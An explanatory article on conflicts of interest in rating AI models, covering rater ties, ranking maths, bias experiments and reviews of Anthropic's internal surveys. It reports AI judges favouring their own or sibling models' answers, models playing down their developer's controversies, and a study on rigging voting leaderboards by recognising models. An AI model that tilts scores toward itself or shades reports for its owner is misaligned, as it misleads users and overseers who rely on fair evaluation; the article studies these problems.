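# Conflicts of interest and bias in human and AI-assisted evaluation of AI models

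## Who rates AI models and what a conflict of interest is

Companies, customers and governments rely on ratings to judge how good or safe an AI model is, because no instrument measures either. People, and increasingly other AI models, score what a model writes or does, or pick which of two models did better. Many of these raters have some tie to the developer, the company or group that built the model. A human rater may work for the developer, own its shares, have friends there or want a job there. An AI rater may have come out of the same training as the model it rates. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could sway the rater's judgment, whether or not it does.

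In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the biggest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical essay that links to METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR had filled in the checklist for AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It answered "No" to the question of whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer, which was literally correct because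 the evaluator was still only discussing a job.

Outsiders are badly placed to judge whether the talks changed any finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. These conclusions are awkward to report to a prospective employer, although investors might have welcomed the news of fast progress.

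### The raters

Developers and research groups pay people to do much of the rating. Some are crowd workers, hired by the task through online platforms. Others are experts, such as doctors or programmers, who rate answers that a layperson could not check. In *Play Favorites*, a study from Amazon Web Services (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a trained in-house team scored 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and conciseness, with three people scoring each answer. The researchers used planted test items to identify raters who were not paying attention. A second, more experienced team rescored 210 randomly chosen answers, and the two teams' scores matched 91% of the time on average.

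Public leaderboards use volunteers to rate models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Anyone can vote, including people who work for the developer of one of the models.

A developer's own staff also rate its models, and much safety testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review. Google DeepMind adds specialist teams who try to get past a model's safeguards. Staff opinion finds its way into outside assessments too: METR's evidence on Anthropic included informal polls and interviews in which employees put themselves at around 12 times their unaided productivity with the company's best internal model, according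 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Outside evaluators are organisations that assess a model or a developer and report the result. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen worldwide. Some now work inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR in October. One organisation may write a test and another run it, so a conflict of interest can arise at either stage. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts those who could write tests into governments, governments working with contractors, grant-funded third parties and the AI companies themselves.

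An AI judge is a model that receives a question, one or more answers and scoring instructions, and returns a score or a choice. It is fast and cheap enough to run on thousands of answers. AI models also do part of the work in evaluations credited to humans. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's.

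### What the ratings are for

Ratings are used to train AI models and to measure them. In training, the developer first collects preference data, which show which of two or more answers a rater preferred. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, it adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. In this last step, the reward model scores millions of answers in place of the raters, and no human looks at most of them. If the raters favoured one developer's style of answer, the reward model learns to score that style higher, and the finished model learns to write in it.

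Ratings used to measure AI models contribute to leaderboard positions, safety findings and decisions on whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluation results feed a cycle of testing and fixing before a release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces how scores reach customers, who cannot inspect a model's abilities, and investors, whose money flows towards high scorers. Regulators also act on scores, since they see published results and incident reports but not the underlying abilities. The paper also notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the developers they assess pay them or buy other services from them.

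### How choices become a ranking

A vote says only that one answer beat another. Turning thousands of votes into a league table takes a statistical model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each contestant a strength and assumes that A's chance of beating B is

A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength).

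Suppose visitors compare models A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times. A is then three times as strong as B. If B beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. That makes A 4.5 times as strong as C, so the formula predicts that A would win 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of its votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Sorting the models by strength gives the ranking. Reward models commonly learn from preference data using the same formula, with a strength for each answer instead of each model.

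Leaderboards tend to show the result on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so A's threefold lead over B comes to about 191. Elo's original method updates the scores after every game, in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results. With a step size of 32, common in chess, a model with an expected win rate of 75% gains 8 points when it wins and loses 24 when it loses. Updating this way makes the final scores depend slightly on the order of the votes. A leaderboard that has all its votes can avoid this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them all at once.

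### Ties, bias and error

Bias is a systematic deviation of ratings in one direction, while random error scatters them in both. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams heavy is biased, while one that gives a slightly different weight each time has random error. Ratings by trained humans contain plenty of random error. In the Amazon study, all three raters agreed in 81% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues caution that such measures are unreliable when most ratings fall into the same few categories, as theirs did.

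Leniency is a systematic deviation in which a rater tends to score everything high, or everything low, regardless of who made it. For example, a teacher who marks all students generously is lenient but doesn't favour any of them.

A conflict of interest differs from all of these because it describes the rater's situation rather than the ratings. A rater who owns shares in a developer may still score its models fairly, while one with no ties may be badly biased, for instance towards long answers.

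Financial ties include salaries, shares, fees, grants and free use of a model. US securities rules have for years defined the financial, employment and business relationships that impair an auditor's independence, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. A whole organisation can also have a tie. NPR reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, has embedded evaluators at Anthropic while it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. A tie to a competitor creates an incentive to mark a model down. *IBIB* (2026), which ranks eleven AI systems for business use, declares that all its authors work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells such systems and competes with several of the ranked vendors. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the systems and took no free credits from vendors, which removed one possible tie, but the larger one, the authors' employment by a competitor,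 remained.

Personal ties are friendships, family and romantic relationships. METR disclosed in one report that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Collegial ties come from work, such as through a former employer, a co-author or a shared office. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. The kinds of ties overlap, and the job talks in the Anthropic case were both financial and collegial.

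*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts, which it describes as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, where disclosure and recusal (keeping the person out of the evaluation) can be used. An evaluator who believes that all advanced AI is dangerous, or that all regulation is foolish, has a stake in the verdict even without any link to the developer.

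### What a tie means for an AI judge

An AI judge has no financial or career interests, but it can have a "tie", which is a fact about how it was made or who controls it that could tilt its scores towards certain models' answers, even if nobody wants a particular result. The closest tie is shared weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In this case the judge is scoring its own answers, and any resulting tilt is called self-preference. A looser tie is shared lineage, where the two models come from the same developer or descend from the same earlier model. Any tilt from this is called family preference. Two models may also share training data, or one may have learned from text that the other wrote. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that models with a common architecture or common training data may evaluate answers in a similar way.

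Ownership is different because the developer that owns the judge has money at stake and decides how to train it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models discuss news stories about AI companies and found that some play down their own developer's controversies. Claude models were often partial to Anthropic, though they disclosed the conflict of interest in a small fraction of answers. The study didn't measure whether owners influence how their models grade rival models, but it makes such influence plausible.

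### A model of a rating

All these influences fit into one equation:

rating = quality of the model + leniency of the rater + relatedness effect + random error

The relatedness effect is how much a rater's tie to a model raises the score the rater gives it. The effect may be zero even when a tie exists. It can also be negative, as when an employee overcorrects in trying to be fair or a rater works for a competitor.

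Take two models on a ten-point scale, A with a true quality of 6.0 and B with 6.5. Nadia has no tie to either developer and marks generously. Tom works for A's developer and marks severely. Leaving random error aside, their ratings come out like this:

| Rater and model | Quality | Leniency | Relatedness effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia on A | 6.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Nadia on B | 6.5 | +1.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
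| Tom on A | 6.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 6.5 |
| Tom on B | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 6.0 |

Tom ranks the weaker model first, but his score for A is lower than Nadia's, so anyone who compared only their scores for A would think Nadia was the biased one. Random error would slightly raise or lower each score. For example, Tom might give A a 6.9 on Monday and a 6.2 on Thursday.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues fit an equation of this form to AI judges, with separate terms for self-preference and family preference. Because a judge may stretch or compress the scale, they also multiply quality by a sensitivity that differs from judge to judge. In their worked example, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the bonus for the judge's own answers is 0.25, so an answer of quality 0.5 receives 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. Average scores can hide this bonus. If the judge's own answers had an average quality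 of 0.3 and its rivals' answers 0.6, the average scores would be 0.49 and 0.48, and the judge would look impartial.

Detecting the bonus requires a separate measure of quality, and the study used its human scores for this. But the human raters were Amazon's, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, which built three of the nine models. If the raters favoured Claude's answers, the method would have understated the self-preference of Claude judges.

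Collecting more ratings reduces only random error. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 / √25, or 0.3, and the average of 900 has one of 0.05, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The relatedness effect doesn't cancel, because it always shifts ratings in the same direction. If a fifth of the raters have a tie to a model that adds one point to their rating, the model's average is expected to be 0.2 too high with either 25 or 900 ratings, but the larger sample makes the wrong figure look more precise. The same problem affects votes. If two models are equally good but one voter in ten recognises model A and always picks it, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 Elo points, however many people vote.

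Averaging across raters does not remove leniency either, unless lenient and severe raters happen to balance. Leniency does little harm in a ranking, because when the same people rate every model, their generosity raises all the scores equally. But a safety finding, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release, depends on the level of the scores. The ideological evaluator's conflict affects that level, and comparing developers would never reveal it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies but deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so its readers depend on the level being right.

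The Anthropic assessment is even harder to check for bias because a single team assessed a single developer. The verdict combines the developer's true rate of progress, how strict the team generally is and any effect of the job talks, and these can't be separated using the verdict alone. A second team without ties could separate them by examining the same evidence, but the public cannot. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged to readers of his post on the report that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

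## How interests and ties sway human raters and their preference data

A rater's interests can change a rating even when the rater doesn't mean to mislead anyone. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" to describe how professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer could write a slanted report and feel as honest as if it were fair.

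People search harder for faults in whatever they want to see lose. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a classic study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a contentious football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students counted fewer fouls by their own team than students from the other university did. A rater who hopes model A will win can likewise check every citation in B's answer but only skim A's. The faults the rater finds in B's answer may all be real, so the written justification holds up if checked.

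People also need less evidence to accept a welcome conclusion. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a sham saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. Students for whom the result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than those for whom the same result was good news.

Interests sway judgment most when the right answer is unclear. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment on fair pay in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair for the longer shift, but only $30.29 when somebody else had worked it. Paying by the hour would give $35.71 and paying everyone the same would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and participants leaned towards the one that favoured them. Raters of AI models often face similar choices.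 Guidelines that ask for both completeness and conciseness don't settle whether a long, thorough answer is better than a short one that leaves something out. Memory can add to the bias, as Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* that negotiators remember more of the facts that favour their own side.

### Experiments that assign people to a side

Comparing a developer's employees with outsiders can't show how much the job itself sways their judgment, because people tend to join companies they already admire. Randomly assigning people to a side removes this problem, so if the two groups then disagree about the same facts, the assignment must have caused it.

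Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave each of 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting standards left the right treatment unclear. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, although the tie was imaginary and nobody's income depended on it. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

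In a second experiment, the same researchers had 112 paid volunteers act out the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates would explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

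How the advisers were paid had no significant effect on these private valuations. Advisers on a flat fee still leaned towards their client, even though they gained nothing by it. In a third experiment, closer acquaintance with the client had no significant effect either. These null results are weak evidence, though, because each experiment had 56 advisers across six conditions, about nine per condition, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

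In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) let two contestants bribe the referee who would choose the winner. The bribes distorted the referee's judgment when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she kept both. Shares in a developer resemble the first arrangement because their value can depend on the verdict. An hourly wage is closer to the second, but the example of the flat-fee advisers suggests that a rater can still be biased when pay doesn't depend on the verdict.

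When people learn their side also matters. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both participants predicted what a judge had awarded and then tried to settle. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, others only after making their predictions. Knowing their side from the start made pairs less likely to settle, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, obtained largely the same results when they repeated the experiment. Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the hypothesis that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.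 Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. A rater who learns which developer wrote an answer only after scoring it therefore has less opportunity to favour that developer.

Telling people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned 391 law students to argue for one side of a US Supreme Court case or to play a judge. After a mock hearing, 50% of those who had argued for the petitioner predicted that their side would win, while 20% of those who had argued against the petitioner and 40% of the judges predicted a win for the petitioner. In most semesters, the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. In the last two semesters, a random half first read a reminder that they were now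 giving an opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 among students who received their roles in class without one. This difference was well within chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe a similar result from a mock investigation of cheating at a university, in which investigators favoured the side they were working for despite instructions to be fair and objective.

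Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case. They gave the same motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students, and the members of 23 pairs did this exercise. Without it, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did. With it, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, the researchers had only warned people about the bias. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but considered themselves immune, and the warning changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements.

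The experiment that most resembles scoring a model comes from forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard scales of how dangerous a person is, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. As part of the deception, the experts attended a two-day workshop, then returned weeks later and met an actual attorney, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with gaps of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defence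 expert 73% of the time at the largest gap. Not every expert was biased, as UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* points out, but most opposing pairs differed by more than chance would explain, so a detailed scoring scheme evidently doesn't prevent this bias.

None of these people were rating AI models. The size of the effect in AI evaluation is unknown, because no published study appears to have compared how raters with and without ties to the developer judge the same model outputs. The effect could be smaller than in the courtroom experiments, because raters are told from the start to be impartial, whereas Spamann's students had just argued for one side. It could also be larger, because employees' ties to a developer last for years rather than the afternoon of an experiment. The auditors, who had a client but no case to argue, are probably the best guide, and they showed one of the smaller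 effects.

### Where a tie can enter preference data

Before a rater compares two answers for a preference dataset, other people choose the questions, write the rules and hire the rater. Afterwards, someone decides which comparisons to keep. Each of these people may have ties to a party with an interest in the result.

The choice of prompts can decide the result, even if every rater is fair. Suppose the home model, the one some people have a tie to, wins 60% of comparisons on programming and 40% on medicine. If the prompts are split evenly between the two subjects, it wins half overall. If 70% of the prompts are about programming, it wins 54%. A product team might choose that mix simply because it knows programming best.

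The guidelines given to raters define in advance what counts as a better response. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is dated but remains one of the fullest accounts of the process. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions themselves and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model therefore reflected their own preferences as well as the raters'. If the people who write the guidelines like how their own model hedges its claims, they may define good hedging to match, and even raters with no ties to the developer will then apply a standard that favours its model.

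Hiring and dismissal can also bias preference data toward a company's taste. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its researchers, and ended up with about 40 contractors. This removes careless people, but also careful ones who disagree with the company's taste. In 2022, Anthropic instead chose crowd workers by spot-checking how well they wrote. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Contractors who know they could lose work for disagreeing with the staff too often have a financial interest in guessing what the staff would prefer.

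Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the choice of raters may matter more than any other decision in an evaluation. It also argues that a company testing its own model faces pressure to define success favourably, even if everyone acts in good faith. Forum AI sells expert evaluation, so it profits if developers agree, but the InstructGPT account supports its point about the choice of raters.

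Independent raters are harder to find when the work requires rare expertise. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as models master the easier test questions, only the hardest ones still separate the best models, and a small group of highly expert people has to write them. They support this with data on over a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies such labour. If only a few dozen people in a field can judge an answer, and several developers are hiring from that field, excluding everyone with ties to a developer may leave nobody to do the work.

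A rater's own ties can influence how they compare answers. OpenAI's trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a good share of the comparisons had no obvious winner. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected over a million comparisons and asked raters how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these grades in training, so a rater could favour a model through both the choice and the grade.

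Finally, the team has to handle disagreements between raters. It might drop the comparisons on which they split, take a majority vote or let a senior colleague decide. The last option leaves the unclear cases, where an interest can most easily sway the decision, to one person, who is often an employee.

More recent accounts give less detail. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe how it built its training data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentions workers hired through data platforms to choose between answers and test safety, but describes no check on their ties. Outsiders can't tell from such documents whether developers, or the data vendors that depend on them for business, ask raters about shares they own, former employers or work for competitors.

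### What happens if one rater in ten has a tie

Suppose two models are equally good and 10% of the raters have a tie to one of them. Those raters pick the home model 80% of the time, while the others split evenly. The home model's win rate is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.53.

Odds of 53 to 47 amount to a lead of about 21 Elo points. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score the home model's answers about 0.12 higher than the other model's, which is the natural logarithm of the same odds, ln(0.53 / 0.47). It gets no information about the raters, so it assigns the extra 0.12 to whatever features distinguish the home model's answers, such as a habit of opening with a summary.

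The effect grows with the share of raters who have a tie:

| Share of raters with a tie | Home model's win rate | Elo lead | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.5% | 10 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 53% | 21 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 53 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 80% | 241 | 1.39 |

When few raters have ties, each additional percentage point of tied raters adds about two Elo points to the home model's rating, and the total can be enough to reverse a ranking. If raters without ties prefer a rival in 55% of comparisons, and tied raters still pick the home model 80% of the time, the rival loses its lead once about one rater in seven has a tie.

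The 80% figure is a strong assumption. It puts tied raters 30 percentage points away from neutral, whereas students on opposite sides in Spamann's experiment differed by 30 points in total. If a tie moved raters by only 8 points (the gap between the two groups of auditors), one tied rater in ten would produce a win rate of 50.8% and a lead of about 6 Elo points, which would be too small to erase most differences between leading models.

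Filtering can make a small bias larger. Suppose three raters judge every pair of answers and, to get cleaner data, the team keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If each vote has a 53% chance of going to the home model, all three raters choose it 14.9% of the time and the rival 10.4% of the time. The home model therefore wins 59% of the remaining comparisons, and its lead triples to about 63 Elo points. The filter magnifies real differences in quality in the same way, so the team could not detect the bias from the filtered data.

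Training can then magnify this preference again. When developers train a model against the reward model, they typically penalise it for straying too far from where it started. If a style wins 53% of raters' comparisons, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that style by e^(0.12/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a style that used to appear in half the answers would appear in about 77% of them. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and the calculation assumes that the two styles are otherwise equally good. Even so, the finished model may use the favoured style in more than 53% of its answers.

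### Public votes

On Arena, a developer's staff, investors, competitors and devoted fans can all vote, and the site can't ask casual visitors to declare their interests. Its main safeguard is that the models are unnamed.

Raters can also identify a model without seeing its name. A model may mention its developer when a visitor asks who made it, and Arena's rules exclude votes cast after an answer reveals the model's identity. Votes from people who recognise a model's style are harder to exclude. Regular users learn to recognise a model by its headings, emoji or way of declining requests, and employees who read its answers every day should recognise it most easily. Raters' ties matter less when they recognise the model less often. If the tied raters in the example recognised the home model only half the time and split their votes evenly the rest of the time, its win rate would fall from 53%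 to 51.5%.

Organised voters, unlike sincere but biased ones, are trying to move the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that software could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to shift a model's position. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) calculated that if 10% of votes were careless or hostile, a model could move by up to five places. Neither study shows that any developer has tried to manipulate the rankings this way. Huang's team worked with the leaderboard's operators on defences, so an attack may well be harder today.

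### Names and labels

Outside anonymous leaderboards, raters often know what they are rating, and a label alone can change their ratings. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. Those who saw the label "AI-generated" rated the headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI model had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

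*Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared advertising copy and campaign messages by human experts and by AI. Raters who didn't know the source tended to prefer the AI's work. Raters who knew the source thought more highly of the human experts' work, but their opinion of the AI's work hardly changed. A relatedness effect would take the same form, mostly raising ratings of one source rather than lowering ratings of the other.

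These experiments contrast people with machines, though, while a rater with a tie would be reacting to a particular developer's name. They can't show how much higher a Google employee would rate an answer labeled as Google's than the same answer labeled as OpenAI's. Measuring that would require showing identical answers to raters whose ties are known, with the developers' names swapped at random, which any developer could do cheaply with its own staff.

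## Employees judging their own company's models

Developers carry out most of the evaluations they cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it, and traced who carried out each evaluation and who funded the evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations traced, developers had carried out 68% themselves.

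The researchers could count only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer leaves a test out of the card because it dislikes the result, that test isn't counted. The count also gives a trivial test the same weight as one the developer used to decide whether to release the model. It doesn't measure how many internal evaluations were biased. A maths test with an answer key leaves staff little room to favour their own model, although they still choose which tests to run and report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources, found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial.

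Employees' opinions matter most when there is no answer key. Developers also rely more on these opinions once a model gets nearly everything right on automated tests, because those tests can no longer measure how much more it can do.

### What staff have at stake

Employees of AI developers often receive a large part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 by reporting a problem that delayed a launch and lowered the company's value by 5%. The incentive to overlook problems is weaker for someone answering a survey with many respondents, since a single answer rarely changes a launch, and strongest for the people who write the conclusions.

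A stock market listing, such as the one Anthropic planned for November 2026, makes this interest more immediate because employees will soon be able to sell their shares. Earlier that year, Anthropic published figures on how much its models were speeding up its own work. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

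An employee's honest claim never to think about their shares when judging a model is weak evidence that the shares don't influence them, because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment badly underestimated their own bias. Taking the shares away might not help much, since an employee paid only in cash still has a salary to protect and colleagues who believe in the product. Reporting a fault a week before launch may also make those colleagues lose months of work.

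Some employees also have an interest in finding that a model is dangerous. A safety team that does so can expect more staff and a bigger say in decisions, and many of its members took the job because they already thought AI was dangerous. A warning about a model's power can also advertise it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. An employee who reported a huge speed-up the following month was supporting his argument as well as encouraging investors.

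### Why evaluators ask them anyway

Staff are often the only people who have used the model they are judging. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it had to learn about them from records and interviews. Employees also know what the company's research work involves and can give an opinion within days of a new model's arrival. Thurnherr and colleagues see the need for information and skill as a reason to consider having developers write tests, despite their conflict of interest.

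Employees sometimes volunteer information that complicates a simple explanation and that an outsider couldn't learn from test scores alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another said that hiring, not AI, was probably the biggest factor behind the company's faster progress.

### The survey of February 2026

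Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the automated tests of this ability were too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

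METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* graded each problem it found with the survey as minor, significant or critical, and graded none as critical. One significant problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

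METR considered the small sample a minor problem. Even if one in ten of the company's employees thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the title and opening sentence that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also rated this framing as minor.

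Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

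Checking only the alarming answers lowers the result even if nobody is pressured. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe that a model has reached a threshold, 80 believe that it hasn't, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. The survey then shows 26 alarming answers, of which 18 are correct and 8 are mistakes. Following up on all 26 removes the 8 mistakes but misses the two employees who wrongly gave a reassuring answer, so the final count is 18. This is closer than 26 to the true count of 20, but the remaining error can only make the result too reassuring.

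One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and dropped the point from its updated review.

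The framing, the selective follow-ups and the miscounted answer would all make the model look less capable. A company that wanted to release its model would have reason to err this way, but so would people running the survey who sincerely expected the answer to be no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though the survey alone would probably not have persuaded it. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

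A small bias matters more when the true value is close to a threshold. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and an error of 2% would be enough to move that figure past 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

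### Twelve times as productive

The employees who estimated in October 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided were answering informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, by clicking emoji. Their estimate was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the median answer was 4 times, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

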